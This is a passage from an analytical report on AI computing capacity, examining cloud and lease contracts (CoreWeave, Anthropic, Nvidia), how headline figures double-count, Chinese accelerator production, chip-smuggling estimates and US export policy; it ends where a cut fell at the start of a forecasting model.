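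Leases that have not started are a large part of the total. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that hyperscalers including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had signed $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not started and were not yet on their balance sheets (Fortune, February 2026).

The seller and the buyer can also report different figures for the same contract. Under the accounting rules, a seller generally leaves out revenue from any period in which the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. If the customer can end a three-year contract at 90 days' notice, the seller may therefore add only about three months of revenue to its remaining performance obligations, while news reports give the contract's full value.

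### CoreWeave's backlog

CoreWeave's headline figure, "revenue backlog", includes its remaining performance obligations and other revenue that it expects from committed contracts (CoreWeave, 2026). All of it depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity. Backlog was probably only modestly larger than remaining performance obligations a year earlier, when backlog was $55.6 billion and the company said on an earnings call that the obligations had reached $50 billion (CoreWeave, 2025).

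TradingPedia's *CoreWeave Surges 14% on Strong Earnings and Guidance Hike* (2026) reports that CoreWeave expects to begin delivering more than half of its backlog by the end of 2026. This share includes a contract's full value once delivery begins, even if CoreWeave has earned little of it. If a five-year contract starts in December, CoreWeave will have earned less than 2% of its value by New Year. The company expects annualised revenue of $20–21 billion at the end of 2026, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). A full year at that rate would use up about 15% of the backlog, though CoreWeave will earn more than that in 2027 if it keeps growing.

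CoreWeave has become less dependent on a single customer. Its largest customer accounted for 85% of its backlog at the start of 2025, but by late that year no customer accounted for more than 35%, according to Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025). CoreWeave names some of its customers. In its results, it announced a contract with Meta worth up to about $14.2 billion, which would be about a quarter of the backlog at the time (CoreWeave, 2025). In an April 2026 press release, it announced a contract with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion. But Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found no mention of Anthropic in the documents CoreWeave had filed with the SEC that year.

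### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic published the registration statement for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026. It describes Anthropic's side of many contracts that cloud companies report only as part of a total. Reuters saw an earlier draft and described it in *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). The table compares that draft with the public version, using the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). SpaceXAI is the Elon Musk company also known as xAI.

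| Partner | Draft, September | Public filing, October | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| Google | $111.1 billion | $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaches the contract |
| Amazon | $110 billion | $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | $44.9 billion | Only after a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
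| SpaceXAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | At 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| AMD | About $20 billion | About $20 billion | Only if AMD breaches the contract, but no fixed amount |
| Nscale | | Up to $44.6 billion | In limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | | $41.3 billion | Partly |
| Further TPU capacity | | $125–150 billion (estimated) | Not stated |
| Total | $518 billion | $782–807 billion | |

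The total grew by more than half in a month, but most of the increase was in new or less firm agreements. Reuters reported that about 80% of the $518 billion in the draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The first four contracts in the table come to $413.7 billion, or 80% of the draft total. In the public filing, they come to $430.6 billion, only 4% more, and make up 53–55% of the total. Nscale's contract is also fairly firm, but Anthropic pays only for capacity that Nscale delivers.

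Anthropic expects substantially all of its computing spending due after 2030 to fall between 2031 and 2045, but it redacted the total dollar amount, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the reserved computing capacity Anthropic expects to have by 2028.

The SpaceXAI contract also appears in the seller's accounts. In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, and that either side could leave with 90 days' notice (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By October, a later version of the same arrangement had a maximum of $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI had delivered everything. Once the initial periods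 end, Anthropic could leave after paying for about three more months, or roughly $9 billion.

### Counting one cluster several times

Anthropic's first large group of leased TPUs shows how multiple counting happens. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies had since raised, part for the TPUs and part for the buildings.

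The TPUs belong to AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this transaction. Investors agreed to lend it $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google TPU systems, which Anthropic leases for five years. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Anthropic's rent to AI XPV Platform is probably part of the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases in its registration statement.

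The buildings are at five sites, each owned by a separate project company. Meridian Arc has the most debt, but the financing at Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt site, is better documented. TeraWulf develops Lake Mariner and has to fund its completion. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents each building once it is delivered, under an initial ten-year lease, and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the project's debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

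| Who announced or disclosed it | What it covers | Dollars | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Planned infrastructure | $50 billion | Not given |
| AI XPV Platform's lenders | Debt to buy TPUs | $34.5 billion | Over 1 GW |
| Broadcom | Maximum payment if Anthropic defaults | $29 billion | The same TPUs |
| Five project companies | Debt to construct data centres | $15.2 billion | 1.43 GW |
| Sum of the headlines | | $128.7 billion | Over 2.43 GW |

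The sum is about 2.6 times the $49.7 billion of debt. It includes the TPUs three times: in Anthropic's plan, in the debt that pays for them, and in Broadcom's guarantee. The power figures separately count the TPUs and the buildings meant to house them, although the five sites can supply only 1.43 gigawatts. Adding Google's support for the rent or Fluidstack's contracts with Anthropic would increase the total but not the number of TPUs.

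An analyst working only from filings could easily treat one project as several, because filings don't always name the companies involved. Cape Fear Advisors found traces of the TPU financing in the filings of Google, Broadcom, Apollo (which led the lending) and Athene. Broadcom named Anthropic in a press release but called it "a customer" in its SEC filing. Google includes its cloud contract with Anthropic in a backlog of hundreds of billions of dollars, without naming Anthropic.

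Press totals can also include deals that are not final. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, which seems to combine a first transaction of about $35 billion with a $36 billion follow-on that Forkast describes as preliminary.

### Nvidia's cloud agreements and guarantees

Nvidia rents computing power from companies that buy its accelerators. Its commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion in July 2026 to $102 billion on 25 October. ABC Color reports that Nvidia uses this capacity for its own research, including chip design, AI models and software for self-driving cars. A cloud company that rents capacity to Nvidia may include the same contract in its remaining performance obligations and count the GPUs in its fleet.

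Another $32 billion covers agreements with neoclouds. Fortune (2026) describes agreements in which Nvidia guarantees payment for a minimum portion of a data centre's capacity, which reassures the neocloud's lenders, and takes a share of the rent above that minimum. Suppose the guaranteed minimum is $600 million a year. If customers pay $400 million, Nvidia covers the other $200 million. If they pay $900 million, Nvidia takes a share of the extra $300 million. The $32 billion therefore doesn't show that Nvidia itself needs that much computing power.

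Nvidia could also have to pay up to $118 billion under guarantees of other companies' obligations. Of this, $105 billion is for PORTS-Pike, a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, an energy and data-centre developer, will own and lease to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia's other guarantees grew from $3.5 billion in July, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026), to $13 billion three months later.

The Ohio guarantees cover defined portions of rent and power payments and part of the buildings' remaining value. They do not pay for accelerators, although the site will host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* estimates that each generation of equipment at the site could bring the company $150–200 billion in revenue, but describes this as an opportunity, not an order.

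Reports give several sizes for the Ohio campus. According to Nvidia (2026), SB Energy and its owner SoftBank will build at least 10 gigawatts of power generation, enough for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia's guarantees cover the first 4.25 gigawatts of that equipment, and it has an option to support the remaining 3.75. Nvidia also puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to its equipment at about 12 gigawatts, or about 16 if Nvidia takes up the option. The 12 gigawatts already include the first 4.25, so adding the two figures would count that capacity twice.

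#### When the guarantees take effect

Nvidia has not paid anything under these guarantees, and none of the nine Ohio buildings is covered yet. Each guarantee starts only when its building is complete and ready for service and OpenAI's lease has begun. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to start in its fiscal 2029, which begins on 31 January 2028, and the rest by 2030. Nvidia's maximum exposure rises as buildings open, then declines as OpenAI pays the rent.

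Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports a looser condition from finance chief Colette Kress, who said the guarantee would apply once financing, land, power and equipment purchases were under way. Nvidia's written description is the better guide, because a project can reach that stage years before a building is ready.

Even after a guarantee starts, a missed rent payment does not immediately oblige Nvidia to pay. SB Energy has filed the guarantee for the first building, and *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) describes the steps. The landlord must notify OpenAI's affiliate and Nvidia, and each has a period in which it can make the missed payment. Nvidia can choose to pay at this stage to keep the lease in force. If the default continues, Nvidia can check the claim and choose a remedy before its main payment falls due. SB Energy redacted the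 length of the payment periods, so outsiders cannot work out how long this would take.

According to Avcioglu (2026), *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, Nvidia would generally cover the gap between the lease's guaranteed minimum value and what the landlord recovers by finding a new tenant or selling the building. Nvidia could also take over the lease. OpenAI would have to reimburse Nvidia, though that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent. The guarantees can end early if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating.

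### From contract dollars to accelerators

Converting a dollar figure into gigawatts requires a rate that matches what the money buys. Nvidia's Ohio estimate implies $35–47 billion per gigawatt for accelerators and the equipment around them. Renting a complete cluster costs much less per year. Anthropic's contract with Volta Infra in Norway is worth $10 billion over six years for 133 megawatts, or about $12.5 billion per gigawatt per year. Jim Chanos calculates that CoreWeave's annualised revenue is $9.2 billion per active gigawatt. As a short seller, he has an interest in making CoreWeave look weak, but the company's published revenue and power figures give almost the same result.

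Anthropic's Microsoft contract is a useful example because its value and dates are public but its power is not. Anthropic will pay at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033 for cloud services that use Nvidia GPUs. The conversion needs four assumptions:

- Microsoft provides all the capacity from the first day, or adds it evenly over two years. The first case gives 6.5 years at full capacity and the second 5.5.
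- The price is between CoreWeave's average revenue and the Volta Infra price.
- Between 80% and 100% of the power reaches the computing equipment, with cooling and other overheads using the rest.
- Each accelerator, with its share of the servers and network, uses between 2,090 watts, Epoch AI's figure for Blackwell, and 2,833 watts. The second figure comes from dividing Ohio's 4.25 gigawatts by the 1.5 million GPUs that Nvidia says they could support.

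| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Payment per year at full capacity | $6.9 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Price per megawatt per year | $12.5 million | $9.2 million |
| Total power | 553 MW | 887 MW |
| Power for computing equipment | 442 MW | 887 MW |
| Power per accelerator | 2,833 W | 2,090 W |
| Accelerators | 156,000 | 425,000 |

The high estimate is 2.7 times the low one. The true number is likely nearer the middle, around 260,000, unless all four assumptions are wrong in the same direction. It could fall outside the range if Anthropic spends more than the minimum, or if much of the money goes to storage and ordinary computing. An analyst who mistook the contract for an equipment purchase would use Nvidia's price per gigawatt and get 0.95–1.27 gigawatts, which is above the high estimate.

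Prices also change quickly. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter, or 37.5% in all. Most of its revenue probably still came from older contracts, so its average understates the price of new capacity. Applying both increases to $9.2 million gives $12.65 million per megawatt, close to the Volta Infra price. The low estimate therefore fits the capacity Anthropic added to its Microsoft contract in autumn 2026 better than the capacity it agreed to earlier.

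Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic's long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion by early 2026 and covered 3.5 gigawatts. That is $119 billion per gigawatt, or nine and a half years of rent at the Volta Infra price, but the Broadcom leases last only five years. The $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases alone would come to $46 billion per gigawatt, which is within the range implied by Nvidia's Ohio estimate. The 3.5 gigawatts may therefore refer only to TPUs leased through Broadcom, with the rest of the money paying for other capacity.

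### What the contracts leave out

Few contracts come with enough public detail to avoid these assumptions. The table gives the main details reported for six of them.

| Contract | Chip | Power | Location | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Volta Infra | Vera Rubin | 133 MW | Norway | Six years |
| Anthropic and Nscale | Vera Rubin | Not reported | Not reported | Into 2033 |
| Anthropic and TeraWulf | Not reported | 401 MW | Kentucky | Delivery from late 2027 to early 2028 |
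| Anthropic and SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Not reported | Initially Colossus 1 and 2 | Full capacity in December 2026 |
| Anthropic and Amazon | Trainium and others | Not reported | Not reported | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| OpenAI and SB Energy | Nvidia | 4.25 GW | Ohio | In phases from 2028 |

Data center landlords tend to disclose power and location, while cloud companies and their customers more often disclose dollar amounts and sometimes the chip. For example, TeraWulf's filing on the Kentucky lease gives the power but not the chip. Anthropic's registration statement lists dollar amounts for each supplier, without the power in gigawatts.

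The length of a contract also doesn't establish when the hardware will start running. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, but if most of the capacity opens in the 2030s, the contract adds little computing power before then. A forecast that spread the payments evenly would then count too many accelerators in the early years.

Reports seldom mention whether a cluster is exclusive to one customer or whether that customer can resell unused capacity. Ohio is an exception on exclusivity, because Nvidia's announcement names OpenAI as the customer for all 8 gigawatts. Nvidia also says it could find another tenant if OpenAI left. The accelerators might then keep running, but an analyst who had assigned them to OpenAI would be wrong about who was using them.

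### How much contracted power is running?

CoreWeave publishes the best regular record of how quickly contracted power becomes usable. "Active" power is already available at its data centres. "Contracted" power is all the power CoreWeave has secured, including active power and any that customers have not reserved. The June figures come from Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* (2026).

| Date | Active power | Contracted power | Share active | Revenue backlog |
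|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 590 MW | 2.9 GW | 20% | $55.6 billion |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW | 41% | $104 billion |
| September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 4.6 GW | 37% | $132.5 billion |

CoreWeave nearly tripled its active power in a year. But even if all the added power came from contracts it already had in September 2025, only 59% of the power contracted then was active a year later. Contracted power that was not yet active grew from 2.3 to 2.9 gigawatts because CoreWeave signed new contracts faster than it opened data centres.

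The speed at which CoreWeave activates capacity varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It added about 500 megawatts in the second quarter of 2026 and just over 200 in the third. Activating the remaining 2.9 gigawatts would take about a year and a half at the faster rate and more than three and a half years at the slower one. One late building can make a large difference. In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its forecast for that year's capital spending by about 40%, mainly because an outside developer was late with a single data centre, and moved most of the amount it cut to the next quarter.

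These company-wide totals do not show whether any particular site opened on time, and active power does not prove that accelerators are installed and running. CoreWeave also has more reason than most companies to open sites quickly, because it earns revenue only after delivery and had $46.9 billion of debt in late 2026. Its record is therefore probably a poor guide to the opening date in Ohio, where SB Energy has to build power plants as well as data centres.

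## Chinese accelerator production and smuggled chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, is not listed on a stock exchange and does not publish how many it makes. Outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to more than 800,000. Chinese companies also buy smuggled Nvidia accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that these totaled between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Both figures matter to US decisions about what Nvidia may sell to China, because the effect of a sale depends on how much computing power Chinese companies can get without it.

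### Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025

The lowest figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, who told a House hearing that China could produce at most 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend accelerators in 2025 (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick used the same number. TrendForce contrasts it with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000. SemiAnalysis put the total at 805,000 (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*).

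Three more estimates are available second-hand. Epoch AI cites one from the brokerage Bernstein, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cites one from the bank Mizuho, and MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* summarises Bloomberg's report on Huawei's internal plans.

Huawei's main products in 2025 were the 910B and the 910C. A 910C combines two 910B-type dies, so the last column of the table gives each estimate in dies.

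| Source | 2025 estimate | What it counts | Logic dies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | Ascends that China could produce | 0.2–0.4 million |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C | 1.05 million |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | Shipments, including the older 910A | 0.7–1.4 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | Shipments of 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs | 1.46 million |
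| Wall Street Journal | Over 800,000 | Planned deliveries of the 910B and 910C | 0.8–1.6 million |
| Bloomberg | 300,000 | Production of the 910C alone | 0.6 million |

The SemiAnalysis total includes accelerators with dies from TSMC as well as from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Bloomberg's sources included Huawei's existing stock of dies in their total, and allowed for Huawei's own estimate of how many dies would fail. The published accounts of the Bernstein, Mizuho and Wall Street Journal figures don't say where the dies came from. Epoch suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only accelerators made entirely in China.

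Bloomberg gives no figure for the 910B, so its total for all Ascends could be close to Bernstein's, but its 910C figure is less than half of SemiAnalysis's. Epoch's best estimate is about 600,000 910Cs and 200,000 910Bs. Epoch follows SemiAnalysis on the 910C because SemiAnalysis published far more detail, though a detailed model can still be based on a wrong assumption about yield or stock.

Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on how many accelerators it sold. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts its 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion. If Huawei sold 200,000 accelerators, that would be $37,500 each, more than Nvidia charged for most H100s. At 805,000, it would be about $9,300 each, close to the roughly $8,500 that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese competitor, charged for its main accelerator. The revenue figure comes from press reports and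 may include servers and network equipment. Even so, it is good evidence that Huawei sold far more than 200,000 accelerators, though not that it made them from Chinese parts.

### Dies and memory from abroad

According to Patel and colleagues, Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. By SemiAnalysis's count, Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 required about 2 million dies. Huawei could therefore have shipped 805,000 accelerators in 2025 even if Chinese factories had made none of the logic dies. Kessler's figure and SemiAnalysis's could both be right if Kessler meant only all-Chinese accelerators.

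Patel and colleagues would reject that reconciliation because they think SMIC can make enough dies for far more than 200,000 Ascends. But their account of SMIC is hard to follow. They say Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC dies, but also that SMIC was on course to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. If SMIC made that many, Huawei hardly needed TSMC's dies that year. Elsewhere in the article, they estimate that even with unlimited memory, Huawei could have made only 1.175 million Ascends in 2025.

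Yield at SMIC is the main unknown. Suppose SMIC uses 5,000 wafers a month for Ascends and each wafer has room for 60 dies. At a yield of 30%, it would make 1.08 million good dies a year, enough for 540,000 Ascend 910Cs at two dies each. At 20% it would make enough for 360,000, and at 50% enough for 900,000. Mizuho put the 910C's yield at around 30%, but SMIC publishes no figure to confirm this.

Patel and colleagues argue that memory limited Huawei's output more than logic did. They estimate that China bought 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly. It shipped 7 million between the announcement of new US controls on 2 December 2024 and the compliance deadline at the end of that month.

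They expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025, but that doesn't clearly follow from their figures. If a 910B needs half as many stacks as a 910C, the shipments they estimate for 2024 and 2025 used about 8 million stacks. Other Chinese designers and faulty packages could account for some of the remaining 5 million. If Huawei still had most of them, it could have built another 600,000 910Cs.

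### Huawei's plans for 2026

| Date | Source | Estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 250,000–300,000 910Cs with Chinese-made HBM |
| Autumn 2025 | Bloomberg | 600,000 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends |
| May 2026 | Tom's Hardware | About 750,000 of the newer Ascend 950PR |
| July 2026 | Wall Street Journal | About 1.5 million accelerators, including 750,000 Ascend 950s |

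SemiAnalysis forecast a steep fall because it expected CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, to produce only about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026. The later reports point to a rise instead. Huawei may have had more memory in stock, bought more abroad, or obtained more from Chinese suppliers than SemiAnalysis thought. The 2026 figures are plans, so Huawei may also miss them.

The Wall Street Journal's sources, as relayed by UDN, described the 2026 figure of 1.5 million as twice the 2025 total. That implies about 750,000 in 2025, close to the Bernstein and SemiAnalysis estimates. But the 2026 figure doesn't fit well with Huawei's revenue forecast of about $12 billion. Together they imply $8,000 per accelerator, down from $10,000 in 2025, even though Tom's Hardware reports that prices for the 950PR have risen by about 20%. The forecast may be too low, because Huawei based it on orders received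 by May. The Journal's sources may also have been counting dies, as Bloomberg's were when they gave a figure of 1.6 million.

Huawei admitted at its September conference that it could not keep up with demand, even as it brought forward the launch of a training accelerator by three quarters (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI developer DeepSeek, told investors that production capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese accelerators from 2026 to 2028.

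### Cambricon's published figures

Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, disclosed in its annual report that it made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. These totals include small chips for devices outside data centres, which Epoch subtracts to find the number of accelerators.

Epoch uses the report's growth rates to calculate that Cambricon made about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 39,000. It assumes that all the units made that year were Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main accelerator, and that the other 14,000 sold were small chips. Dividing 2024 small-chip revenue by 14,000 gives a price of 471 yuan (about $65) per chip. At the same price, Cambricon would have sold about 7,200 small chips in 2025, which leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s.

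The first step is doubtful, because production also covers every product line. Cambricon could have sold more than it made in 2024 by using up old stock. But the error hardly affects the estimate of accelerators sold in 2025, which ranges from about 103,000, if the small chips cost half as much as Epoch assumes, to 117,000, if Cambricon sold no small chips. For Huawei, which publishes no totals, the highest estimate is four times the lowest.

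Cambricon's accelerators have added little to China's computing power so far. Epoch counts a Siyuan 590 as 0.26 of an H100, so 110,000 of them equal about 29,000 H100s. Bloomberg reports that Cambricon aims to make 500,000 units in 2026.

### How researchers estimate smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) combines two estimates of how many Nvidia chips smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. One starts with chips that went missing outside China, and the other with chips for sale inside it.

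Epoch's diversion estimate uses court cases and press investigations. These describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, with the computing power of 282,000 H100s, and two cases make up almost 90% of that power. In one, US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted up to $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, but their indictment places only $510 million of it in China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 reached China. Epoch leaves out shipments that authorities are known to have stopped, so seizures show which routes smugglers use but don't add to the total.

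Epoch AI reduces the alleged amounts to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks has become known. It puts this share at 10–80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total would be 520,000 at a 25% share, 1.3 million at 10%, and about 160,000 at 80%. The range is wide because smugglers can conceal what they do. Gregory Allen told Congress in written testimony that some had copied serial numbers from servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

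Epoch estimates resales by multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 vendors that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the middle values of the two ranges gives about 118,000 chips, while the lowest values give under 8,000 and the highest give 1.8 million. Epoch then adds chips that buyers import without a vendor.

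The vendor figures come from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, which also found 132 online listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces. From the quantities some sellers gave, its researchers inferred a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several sellers may advertise the same chips, and a stock on one date does not show how many chips they sell in a year.

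| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch, diversion | 2024–2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch, resale | 2024–2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch, combined | 2024–2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

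These estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, started from the CNAS estimate for 2024, and Epoch adapted the CNAS method for its resale estimate. Epoch's combined range is also probably too narrow. Epoch averages random draws from its two estimates, which lets an error in one offset an error in the other. But some cases appear in both estimates, and if one method is wrong, averaging doesn't remove the error.

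Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has reason to hide the destination from Malaysian customs but less reason to hide the goods on arrival, because selling these chips is legal in China. The $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro case's value of about $17,700 each. But trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. For example, importers usually record where goods were made, while exporters record where they are going next.

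#### Where smuggled chips appear in ownership data

According to the summary of Epoch AI's ownership method, the method does not explicitly model smuggled chips in mainland China. Epoch has since added them to its charts as a separate category, using the range from its smuggling study. This doesn't increase the world total, because Nvidia has already recorded the chips as sold, but it reassigns computing power to China from other owners, probably smaller Asian cloud companies.

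Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would then make up 19% of the country's computing power at the low end of the range, 35% at the median and 57% at the high end.

### What the production estimates mean for export policy

Suppose US officials who want to limit China's computing power are deciding whether to let Nvidia sell it a weaker accelerator. The table compares possible imports with two estimates of what Huawei added in 2025. If Huawei made 200,000 accelerators and all were 910Cs, it added about 150,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch's estimate of about 800,000 Ascends equals 530,000 H100-equivalents. An H200 counts as one H100 and an H20 as about 0.15.

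| Nvidia chips allowed | H100-equivalents | Increase if Huawei made 200,000 | Increase if Huawei made 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million H20s | 150,000 | 100% | 28% |
| 200,000 H200s | 200,000 | 133% | 38% |
| 600,000 H200s | 600,000 | 400% | 113% |

Export controls look effective if output is at the lower figure, and weaker if it is at the higher one. Selling a million H20s would double the new supply in the first case and increase it by just over a quarter in the second. Converting H20s to H100 equivalents understates their value for running models, because an H20 has more memory than an H100.

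The case for export controls depends on whether Huawei can keep making accelerators, as well as on how many it makes. Patel and colleagues give one of the highest estimates of Huawei's output, but they strongly defend the controls. They argue that Huawei was using up foreign memory it could not replace, so selling Nvidia chips to China would only help the country until its own production caught up. They recommend allowing sales of better Nvidia chips only once China can make comparable chips in large volumes. Their argument depends on the fall in Huawei's output that they predicted for 2026, and the company's reported plans suggest that this fall hasn't happened.

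#### The arguments over the H20 and H200

The US government lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, three months after imposing them. Lutnick argued that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. According to Patel and colleagues, he also said that China would not restart rare earth exports until H20 sales resumed. Neither argument depends on Huawei's output being high. If Lutnick's own figure of 200,000 was right, H20 sales would have added a great deal to China's supply, and he was apparently willing to accept that.

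Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. His argument is more persuasive if Huawei can make enough accelerators to replace Nvidia's. If it can't, some customers who lose access to Nvidia's accelerators will have to go without, although the extra demand may still help Huawei pay for new factories.

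Chinese officials had their own reasons to limit purchases. They worried about relying on American technology, raised security concerns about Nvidia's products and took Lutnick's remark as an insult. According to UDN, vice-premier Ding Xuexiang said large AI companies that refused to use Chinese chips were traitors. Patel and colleagues suspected that China was exaggerating its lack of interest in the H20 to get permission to buy a better chip.

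In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering H200 exports case by case. The rule requires independent testing in the United States and limits shipments to China and Macau to half of what US customers receive for domestic use. Outsiders can't check whether Nvidia meets that limit because Nvidia does not publish H200 shipments by country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government also lacks the customer data it needs to enforce its controls.

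### Licences and shipments in November 2026

Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s and other licensed Hopper products to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, now interim chief executive, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter ending 25 October.

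US approval was never enough to get many H200s into China. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. The United States approved 10 Chinese buyers, each reportedly allowed up to 100,000 H200s, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that most of each allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The Information reported that China's own approvals could total fewer than 200,000.

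CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $22,000–30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000–109,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost $13–18 billion. The report doesn't say who owns the chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia may still own most of them, or it may have sold them to server makers in other quarters.

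Prices suggest that neither smuggling nor legal imports have met demand. By the end of October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful but comply with US export rules.

The US government never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell accelerators to China. Chinese companies can still use them by renting computing power in other countries, and none of the smuggling estimates cover this rented computing power. On 16 November, the Trump administration moved to limit such rentals, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The administration plans to scrutinise exports to several countries more closely and to limit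 sales to foreign data centres that intend to give Chinese companies remote access.

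## How the missing data affect forecasts of computing power

Forecasters have to estimate most of the quantities that determine how many accelerators the industry can make. The world's computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so an error in the current total usually moves a forecast by only months. Mistakes about the growth rate, or about which input is in shortest supply, can cause larger errors. The missing data also matter more for forecasts about a single AI developer than for forecasts of the world total.

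### The bottleneck model

An accelerator needs logic dies, HBM, packaging, a substrate and a powered site to run in. A forecaster can estimate how many accelerators each of these inputs would allow in a year, then take the smallest number. The calculation for each input is:

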